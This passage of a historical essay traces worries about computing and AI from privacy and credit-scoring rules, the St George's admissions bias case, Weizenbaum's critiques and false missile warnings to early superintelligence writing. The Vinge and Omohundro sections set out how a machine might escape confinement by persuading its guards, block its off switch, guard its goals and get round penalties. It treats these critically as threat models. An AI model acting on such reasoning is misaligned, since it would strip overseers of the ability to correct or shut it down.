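3. People must be able to prevent an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. An organisation that keeps personal records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

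The fifth principle requires data to be good enough for its intended use. An address list in which one entry in twenty is out of date will do for mailing a magazine, but not for deciding whose benefits to stop. Congress wrote much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which Kraus treats as the culmination of the fears that the data center had aroused. Under the Act, federal agencies had to keep the records they used to make decisions about people as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as fairness reasonably required. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted half a century later, has similar wording.

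None of these rules prevented a lender from using accurate data unfairly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. By then many lenders were using credit scores, so someone had to decide when a scoring system was good enough to rely on. A simple scorecard might give an applicant 20 points for five years in the same job and 15 for owning a home, then approve anyone with more than 100.

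The Federal Reserve Board's Regulation B defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The lender must build the system to predict creditworthiness, using data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The lender must then validate it by showing, with accepted statistical methods, that the scores separate good risks from bad ones. This validation must be repeated from time to time, because a scorecard that worked in a boom may fail in a recession.

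Only lenders whose systems passed these tests could score an applicant's age directly, and applicants aged 62 or over could not lose points for their age. No lender could score race or sex, however well either might predict repayment. The rules thus treated accuracy and fairness as separate requirements.

They also left two gaps. A lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so a lender that had always refused a neighbourhood had little evidence that its residents were good risks. A factor such as an applicant's address can also stand in for race where Black and white families live in different districts. A scorecard that left out race could therefore still reproduce much of an old pattern of refusals.

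### The admissions program at St George's

The best-documented early case of a program that reproduced such a pattern comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The main contemporary account is *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Staff rejected about three quarters of the applicants from their forms alone, invited the rest to interview and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those they interviewed.

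Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member who assessed applications, thought a computer could do this first sorting. He wanted to save his colleagues time and remove inconsistencies in their treatment of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and the other assessors made their choices and wrote a program to mimic them. In 1979 the school tested the program by having both it and the assessors grade that year's applicants.

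By then, after repeated changes, the program's results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings, Lowry and Macpherson report. IEEE Spectrum says instead that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 per cent of the time. These measures differ, because two sets of marks can be correlated without being equal, but either would make the program a close imitation of the panel. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

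The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and being a woman took off three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson give no point values, but *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes a test that is consistent with those figures. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office and saw an administrator, William Evans, using the program. He asked Evans to enter one applicant first as a white man and then, changing nothing else, as a woman who was not white.

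The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told Collier that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The difference of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points subtracted, while Collier saw points added. Collier was writing 34 years later, and a single comparison is not enough to separate the effect of sex from that of race. But Evans told him that the program penalized applicants who were not white much more heavily than women.

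Some people at St George's had known about the problem for years. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong with it before the school formally adopted it. In 1984 Evans raised the matter with his manager, who told him to keep it confidential in case Collier heard of it. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse". Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act.

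The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, a minister told the House of Commons (UK Parliament, *St George's Medical School*). The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex. About 42 of them would have received an offer if they had done as well at interview as other candidates. The school tried to trace people it might have wronged and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice ordering the school to stop discriminating.

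Lowry and Macpherson thought it important that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The comparison with other schools supports them. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had names that did not sound European, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, which suggests that human selectors elsewhere may have discriminated more. In the early 1990s, British medical schools were still less likely to accept applicants from ethnic minorities, after allowing for qualifications.

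Automation did, however, make the discrimination more consistent. Human assessors differ, so an applicant with a foreign name might get a fair-minded reader. The program applied the same penalty to every such applicant. Franglen had hoped this consistency would make selection fairer, but it removed that chance. Automation also made the discrimination much easier to prove, because an investigator could read the penalty in the program, whereas a prejudiced assessor can always say that an applicant seemed weak. Few people had read the program, though, and the Commission criticised the many staff who had no idea what it contained, as well as those who knew and failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that the national application form ask about ethnic origin, since nobody can detect a low acceptance rate without knowing who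 applied.

### How a program picks up bias from past decisions

Franglen need not have intended any of this, because he judged his program by how often it matched the panel's decisions. Suppose a school has 100 old applications and the panel's decision on each. Grades explain all but ten of the decisions, and in those ten the panel rejected applicants with foreign names whose grades were good enough. A program that uses only grades will match the panel on 90 of the 100. If the author adds a penalty for foreign names, just large enough to push those ten below the cutoff, the program will match on all 100, and anyone judging it by that figure will regard the penalty as an improvement.

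Franglen made such adjustments by hand. A learning program makes them automatically, much as Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula, and it will learn the penalty even if nobody is thinking about race. Deleting the name from the data may not help, because the program can use place of birth or another detail that tends to correlate with the name. Even accurate records of the selectors' decisions can be a bad guide to who deserved an interview.

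American credit rules required a stricter test than the one St George's used. Regulation B required lenders to compare their scores with people's creditworthiness, whereas St George's compared its program's scores with the opinions of the panel the program was to replace. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the program reproduced the panel's preferences. Comparing the scores with students' later examination results would have been more informative, though the school had no such results for the applicants it had rejected.

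### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias

In 1996 the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which gave the first widely used classification of such bias. They called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Under this definition, random mix-ups in credit files are not bias, because they are not systematic. A lender that refuses people who have repeatedly failed to repay is not biased either, because the refusals are systematic but not unfair.

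*Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are older than the system. St George's is a clear case, since the selectors had their preferences before Franglen wrote the program.

*Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers solve technical problems. Friedman and Nissenbaum discussed airline reservation systems, which showed travel agents only a few flights at a time because the screens were small. Agents made most of their bookings from the first screen, so the ranking rule could cost an airline a lot of business even if its flights were just as good. Reducing the harm required a technical change, such as a larger screen, rather than a change in attitudes.

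*Emergent bias* appears only after people start using a system, usually because society or the users have changed. American hospitals had used a national matching program since the 1950s to assign new doctors to their first posts. It treated each applicant separately, which caused little trouble while few women studied medicine. As more women qualified, more applicants were married to each other and wanted jobs in the same city, and the program served these couples worse than single applicants.

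The three kinds of bias need different remedies. Designers can look for preexisting bias in the decisions and data they start with, and for technical bias by asking how a ranking or display will affect the people who depend on it. Someone must keep watching for emergent bias after the system is released. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted freedom from bias to count among the standard tests of a good system, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

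It is unclear how much of this reached AI researchers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes algorithmic bias as a "fully fledged academic endeavor" by the late 1990s, which would count against any claim of general neglect. That description seems generous. One of its examples of early technical work is a "fairness index" from 1984, but that index measured how evenly a shared computer system divided its capacity among users and had nothing to do with race or sex. Friedman and Nissenbaum published in a journal on information systems, and their work belonged to the study of computer ethics and design. AI researchers would not have counted most of the systems that prompted the concern, such as credit files and scorecards, as AI.

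John MacCormick's recollection in *I accidentally created a racist A.I. algorithm in 1998* (2023) suggests that little of this concern had reached the field. In 1998 he was a doctoral student working on a program that followed a person's head on video, partly by looking for skin-coloured areas. To teach it what skin looked like, he photographed himself and two or three people who happened to be in the building, all of them white. He says he realised what he had done only when his adviser asked him to demonstrate the program to visiting executives, who turned out to be Japanese. It worked reasonably well on them, but he saw that it could easily have failed. He recalls that he could still publish the results with no apparent oversight or consequences.

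MacCormick's program was also harder to check than the one at St George's. An investigator could read Franglen's penalties, but MacCormick's model of skin colour was a table of 12 computer-generated numbers, and nobody could have told from them that the model favoured white skin. To find the bias, someone would have had to test the program on different people, as researchers later did with commercial face-analysis systems and scores that predict reoffending.

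One student's memory is not enough to show that the whole field neglected present-day harms. Any such neglect is hard to blame on fear of takeover, because few AI researchers in these decades worked on takeover either.

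## Critics of AI research and of military computing, 1966–1989

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, most critics of AI came from outside the field. Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped to write the five principles for personal records in 1973, was an exception. In 1966 he published a program that seemed to hold a conversation, and people's reactions to it turned him against much of his colleagues' work.

### How ELIZA worked

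In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program step by step. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to MIT's shared computer, and the program searched the sentence for keywords. If it found several, it gave priority to the highest-ranked one. Each keyword had templates for cutting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from those parts.

Suppose the user typed "It seems that you hate me". One template for the keyword "you" matched sentences that contained "you" and ended in "me". The program put the words in between, here "hate", into a stock phrase and replied "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled "envy" or "photograph" in the same way, because it had no information about what the words meant. If it found no keyword, it made a remark that would suit almost anything or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

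Weizenbaum's best-known script made ELIZA answer roughly like a psychotherapist. He chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they supplied the understanding themselves. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, including the mental processes of interpretation and misinterpretation involved, and never set out to invent the chatbot.

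Weizenbaum expected his explanation of ELIZA to break the spell, since someone who has seen the rules thinks "I could have written that", but it did not. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recalls that his secretary asked for privacy while she typed to the program. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists two other reactions that shocked him: some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, and some therapists proposed automated therapy.

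Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist working on a program called Doctor at Stanford, thought automation might improve treatment, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. Patients in state psychiatric hospitals had very little time with a human therapist. Weizenbaum did not dispute this shortage, but he objected to the idea that a program that understood nothing could fill it.

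### Decisions that computers should not make

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience nobody can put into language.
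3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge from a different kind of life, so its intelligence would remain alien to ours in some human affairs. A judge sentencing a young thief, for example, has been young and has probably been tempted to steal. A computer could have a complete description of temptation and still lack that experience. Weizenbaum accepted that it might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he thought it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, so a computer whose verdicts were usually right would not have changed his mind.

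Weizenbaum made the same objection to computer therapy. McCarthy wondered what could be wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that surgeons had also claimed to cure mental disorders by lobotomy, and that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

Step 3 needs more support than Weizenbaum gave it. Impersonal treatment is not always degrading. Buchanan points out that voters want officials to count their ballots without knowing who they are. Human understanding also doesn't guarantee decent treatment. The selectors at St George's had everything Weizenbaum thought a computer must lack, and they still marked applicants down for having foreign names.

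The book also makes a more practical argument about responsibility. Many programs had become so complex that nobody understood the basis for their decisions, and Weizenbaum thought that managers and physicians who relied on them no longer felt responsible for the results. Johnson and Kobler had described this danger in 1962. The argument fits St George's very well, since many of the staff there had no idea what their program contained.

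Weizenbaum also worried about surveillance. ARPA was paying for research on programs that recognise speech, and he predicted that governments would use them for snooping. As evidence he cited a *New York Times* report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He thought the agency had left out telephone calls only because its computers could not yet understand them.

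### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, who now ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called his review "An Unreasonable Book". He objected most strongly to Weizenbaum calling some research "obscene". Weizenbaum applied the word to computer therapy and to experiments connecting an animal's brain to a computer, but had not defined it. McCarthy feared that officials and activists would use such a vague standard to stop any research they disliked. His *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

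He also rejected the claim that a computer's different experience must leave it unable to understand people. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. Their case shows that a mind can manage with far less sensory experience than most people have. But they still have human bodies and grow up among other humans, so it doesn't show that a computer could manage without either.

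McCarthy wanted to blame bad decisions on "the wrong assumptions" behind a program, which might be no more than wrong data, rather than on rationality itself. He was right that false data can ruin a sound calculation. But someone has to notice that the data are false, and Weizenbaum complained that people who trusted a program stopped looking for such errors.

McCarthy withdrew a sentence linking Weizenbaum's book to the politics of the "new left", admitted he had been wrong to call science the main source of all knowledge, and conceded that work on a computer therapist was premature. He then challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT.

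Other researchers were less hostile. Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, congratulated McCarthy on his review but enclosed his own notes on the book's good points, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), written after a seminar with Weizenbaum. He thought "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured some important concerns. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that people should trust a complex program only after experience had validated it, which is close to what American law already required of credit scores.

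Stanford's computer scientists planned to issue the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan together, and they invited Weizenbaum to answer. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his. Weizenbaum's colleagues read him closely, although several of them thought he had insulted them.

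Buchanan treated one of Weizenbaum's points as a research problem. He asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and thought a program became less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning. Buchanan was then helping to develop MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for infections and could show a doctor which rules led to its advice. This work on explanation was perhaps the closest mainstream AI came in the 1970s to working on the harms Weizenbaum described. It did not address discrimination, because a program can show exactly how it applied an unfair rule.

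### What researchers said about machines surpassing people

McCarthy's review also discussed machines more intelligent than people. He thought an artificial intelligence would have whatever motives people chose to give it. He advised its makers to motivate it at first only to answer questions, and to ask it for the full consequences of each possible action rather than just a way to reach a fixed goal. This is sensible advice for a case like Wiener's bottle factory, but it assumes that people will know how to give a machine exactly the motives they intend, which Wiener had doubted.

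The most alarming quotation of the period, attributed to Minsky by *Life* magazine in November 1970, may not be genuine. In an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, *Life* quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon have incalculable powers. The article is also the source of the remark, often attributed to Minsky, that people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. Minsky later said that *Life* had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he expected, though it does show what the magazine told its readers.

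In 1972 Donald Michie, who led the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Most thought machines would need more than 20 years to reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Yet hardly anyone was working on the risk, perhaps because such machines seemed so far off or because none existed to study.

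### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The two most famous attacks on AI in these years were about whether it could do what its researchers promised. One was *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people get through ordinary life by relying on their bodies and on a sense of what matters in a situation, rather than by following rules. He thought programmers could not write this down as a list of facts. If he was right, the programs of his day were not leading to human intelligence, and nobody needed to fear that they would take over. Seymour Papert of MIT had answered an earlier version of the argument in a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

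The mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned him specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but not the ambition to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. He criticized AI for delivering too little and did not warn that it would do harm.

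Lighthill's influence outside Britain is uncertain, although people often blame him for a collapse in funding during the 1970s. In the same year as his report, the US Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, because it thought the military had gained too much power over universities. The agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

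In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project, Fifth Generation Computer Systems. Garvey puts its budget at $500 million. The project aimed to produce new hardware and AI software, partly inspired by the *expert systems* of Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, for example, applied doctors' rules about infections.

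Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of wealth, and that Japan would become the dominant industrial power by controlling the machines that processed it. They warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" and wanted a large national AI project in response.

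In response, thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Garvey describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme. Its three showpieces were to be a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force fighter pilots, and a system to help navy commanders manage a battle. Britain started a $500 million programme, and the European Community committed $1.5 billion over five years.

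Weizenbaum reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He noted that 25 years earlier, Simon and Newell had already claimed nearly everything the Japanese were now promising. The book promised "other compelling reasons" besides defence for an American project, but he could find none in the forty pages that followed. He told students to find out what their work would be used for, because he thought it would very probably be used for weapons.

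Weizenbaum also attacked Feigenbaum and McCorduck's picture of daily life with AI. They imagined a robot that would look after old people and never tire of their stories, and he called this programming a machine to lie to them. They also imagined a newspaper that would learn what made its reader angry and supply the names of groups campaigning about it. He pointed out that such a system could supply the same names to the police. Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered with a mocking letter about the "powerful villains" to whom he had compared them, and Weizenbaum replied that its tone offended him.

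### False missile warnings and their lessons

Other critics of Strategic Computing focused less on how computers would affect human relationships than on what computers might do in a nuclear crisis, and they could cite recent cases.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data meant for tests and training had got into the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, the displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a failed 46-cent chip. Both times, officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles and called off the alert.

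In 1981 computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began discussing such dangers by email. Their group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1983. Its members included AI researchers such as Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated language-understanding program and later served as the group's president.

Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of Strategic Computing. They argued that any computer system, with or without AI, may behave wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee. Designers usually find such faults by using a system and repairing it when it fails, but nobody can test a missile-warning system in a real nuclear war. The three therefore opposed using AI to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

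Smith explained the difficulty further in a 1985 paper, "The Limits of Correctness". Programmers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires. But the specification is based on a simplified model of the world, and no proof can show that the model includes everything important. His example was an American early-warning radar in Greenland that in 1960 reported a missile attack when the moon rose. The radar was working, but its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon, so even a perfect program built to the same specification would have raised the alarm.

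CPSR's concern fits neither side of the later division between present-day harms and takeover. The warning computers were already in service and had already failed. The 1979 failure was a problem of data quality, in which the system treated data from an exercise as real, but it could have led to nuclear war. On the scales that Prunkl and Whittlestone later proposed, the technology was ordinary and the harm extreme. The danger required only a false report and a few minutes in which to respond, not a machine with superior intelligence or aims of its own.

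CPSR made the same argument against President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, whose software would have had to work in its first real use. The group's influence is hard to judge. The programme outlasted the 1980s, and the end of the Cold War probably weakened it more than any argument about software did.

### Did promises and threats pay for AI?

Garvey argues that AI researchers first raised money by promising intelligent machines and then, after those promises failed and ARPA cut its support, by warning that Japan would build such machines first. If he is right, alarm about AI has helped fund AI research at least once.

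His best evidence for the promises comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who recalled that colleagues could not promise ARPA less in a new proposal than in the previous one, "so they promised more". But Communications of the ACM describes ARPA as giving money to well-connected groups without formal competition or any commitment to specific results. Researchers whom the agency's managers trusted had less need to make public forecasts. Congress's 1973 restriction also gave ARPA a reason, unrelated to broken promises, to cut AI funding.

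The depth of the slump is also in doubt. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, so the few laboratories that depended on ARPA may still have had severe cuts. But the increase shows that interest in AI kept growing when researchers' promises had supposedly lost credibility.

The evidence that alarm about Japan helped to start Strategic Computing is more direct. Asked later whether his book had contributed, Feigenbaum said it had "a huge influence" and had won over congressional staff, though he had an interest in saying so. The book cannot have prompted the companies' consortium, which they began to organise in 1982, a year before it appeared, but they may have been reacting to the announcement in Tokyo. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to pay. The book quotes an official who offered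 to fund an American project if someone could think of "a good defense application". The alarm about Japan probably helped to sell Congress a programme that the military already wanted.

Critics have since accused people who warn about takeover of promoting AI in the same way. Feigenbaum's case makes the accusation plausible. He warned that a rival would get AI first, so the obvious remedy was to give American AI researchers more money, and he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. But Wiener warned about the machines themselves and recommended caution, and CPSR wanted the military to rely on computers less, so neither of their warnings gave a government a reason to build AI faster.

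A warning about takeover can still advertise AI unintentionally, because anyone who believes a machine could seize power must also believe it will be extremely capable. Whether a particular warning worked as promotion depends on what its author asked for and who received money afterwards. That is a separate question from whether the warning was true. Feigenbaum stood to gain from the alarm about Japan, but people learned it was false only when the Fifth Generation project ended without giving Japan control of the computer industry.

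## Superintelligence as a subject outside mainstream AI, 1988–2013

Feigenbaum had warned that a rival country would control the most intelligent machines, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected that in the end no country would. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots would succeed humanity as its descendants, and he welcomed the prospect. To estimate when computers would match the brain's raw power, he compared the retina with programs that did similar work, such as finding edges in a picture, and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

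About ten years later, in a passage from *Robot* quoted in Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, Moravec described how people could lose out without a robot revolt. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Simon's appeal to comparative advantage had not ruled this out. Moravec thought governments could use taxes to support people from the robots' output, "perhaps for a long while".

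Moravec was a leading figure in robotics, but most of the people who developed the subject over the next 25 years had no comparable position in AI research.

### Vinge's dated forecast

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he presented a paper about what he called the Singularity, the point when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. He thought progress would then be so fast that nobody could predict it from existing models.

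In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text he was more careful, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if the Singularity was not going to happen, improvements in computer hardware should begin to level off in the early 2000s.

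The date depended heavily on how much computing the brain does. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be ten billion times less powerful. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 50. Vinge added that the software would probably take longer than the hardware.

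He saw no reliable way to stop or contain such a machine. Each advance in automation gives an army or a company such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else build it first. Locking the machine away would fail because of its speed. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have almost two years to plan for every minute of theirs, and it could offer helpful advice that would also set it free. Strict built-in rules would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer versions without them.

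The argument that a machine could not be kept confined assumes that it would want to get out. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, but people dislike prison for human reasons that a machine may not share. Wiener likewise did not explain why a machine would want freedom when he compared machines to slaves.

### Joy's essay and its critics

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots and become almost immortal, and he gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that disturbed Joy most described people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society became too complex to run without them. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide", the word Wiener had used in 1964.

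The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Because the scenario involves no seizure of power, it is closer to the slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues later described than to a robot revolt.

Joy published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines from individual molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident might spread without limit. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

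Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, noted that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter (quoted by the Foresight Institute in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*).

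The most detailed reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision for ignoring how public opposition and regulation can slow a technology. They wrote that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power to a crawl, and consumer boycotts were now doing the same to genetically modified food. They also thought Joy's worries about robots were premature, because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old.

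The point about learning was reasonable given the machines of 2000, but later progress in language and learning has badly weakened it. The point about society doesn't depend on those machines, but it does assume that people will have enough time to notice a danger and respond. Vinge's central argument was that they might not. Nuclear power took decades to spread, which gave its opponents plenty of time.

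Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy for admitting that there could be trouble ahead, when so many of his colleagues said there would be none. They did not complain that he was distracting people from the harm computers were already doing.

### The Singularity Institute and friendly AI

On 27 July 2000, three months after Joy's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer of 20 who at first wanted to bring about superintelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name, dates his "Coding a Transhuman AI" to two months before the founding. He soon decided that a superintelligence would not be good for people unless somebody designed it to be, and the institute turned to that problem.

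Yudkowsky called his goal *friendly AI*, meaning a superintelligence that reliably has good effects on humanity. He thought designers had to build friendliness in from the start, while accepting that their designs might be flawed and that the machine would keep changing itself. In a 2008 chapter he wrote that an unfriendly AI need not hate people to harm them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

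Designers also have to decide what goals to give the machine. Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. A first AI would study human nature and work this out before anyone built the final one. This would avoid writing one programmer's opinions into the machine permanently. But people might still disagree after such reflection, and the first AI would already have to be trustworthy for people to rely on its answer. Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it also depended on the machine already being trustworthy.

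Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a well-known criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He argued that its claims were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely. He preferred "tool" AI, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does. McCarthy had given similar advice in 1976. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in writing.

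### Omohundro's argument about subgoals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro provided what Vinge had left out, a reason why a machine might want to escape. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that systems with very different goals would develop the same tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. His ten-minute version, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), used a robot that cares only about playing chess. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

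1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.
2. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it will try to stay on.
3. If someone changes its goal to checkers, its future self will play less chess, so it will protect its goal.
4. Better algorithms would improve all its later games, so it will try to improve itself.
5. More energy, matter and computing time help with almost any goal, so it will try to acquire them, and nothing in the goal of playing chess makes it care whom it harms.
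6. A harmless goal can therefore lead to harmful behaviour.

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. Blocking the off switch would take time worth 100 wins and has an even chance of working. Trying is worth half of 900, or 450 wins, while doing nothing is worth none, so the robot tries. If its designers deducted 500 points for any attempt, trying would be worth minus 50, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But a robot that expects 2,000 wins would still gain 450 points by trying. Omohundro also expected a clever system to treat such barriers as problems to solve, for instance by building a second machine to do what it could not do itself.

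He allowed for exceptions. A robot told to maximise its recorded number of wins might increase the number without ever playing. In a conflict, a system might add revenge to its goals, because a credible threat can deter an attacker.

Responsible Intelligent Systems, in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), objected that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search through board positions, none of which represents someone unplugging the computer. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that can predict how events in the world will affect its goal and act accordingly. He had limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but he also thought that all the designs discussed at the conference would become such systems, which is much less certain.

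Omohundro's argument did not need a machine with human feelings, which made it stronger than Wiener's comparison with slaves. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected listeners to start thinking about safe designs, but some stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

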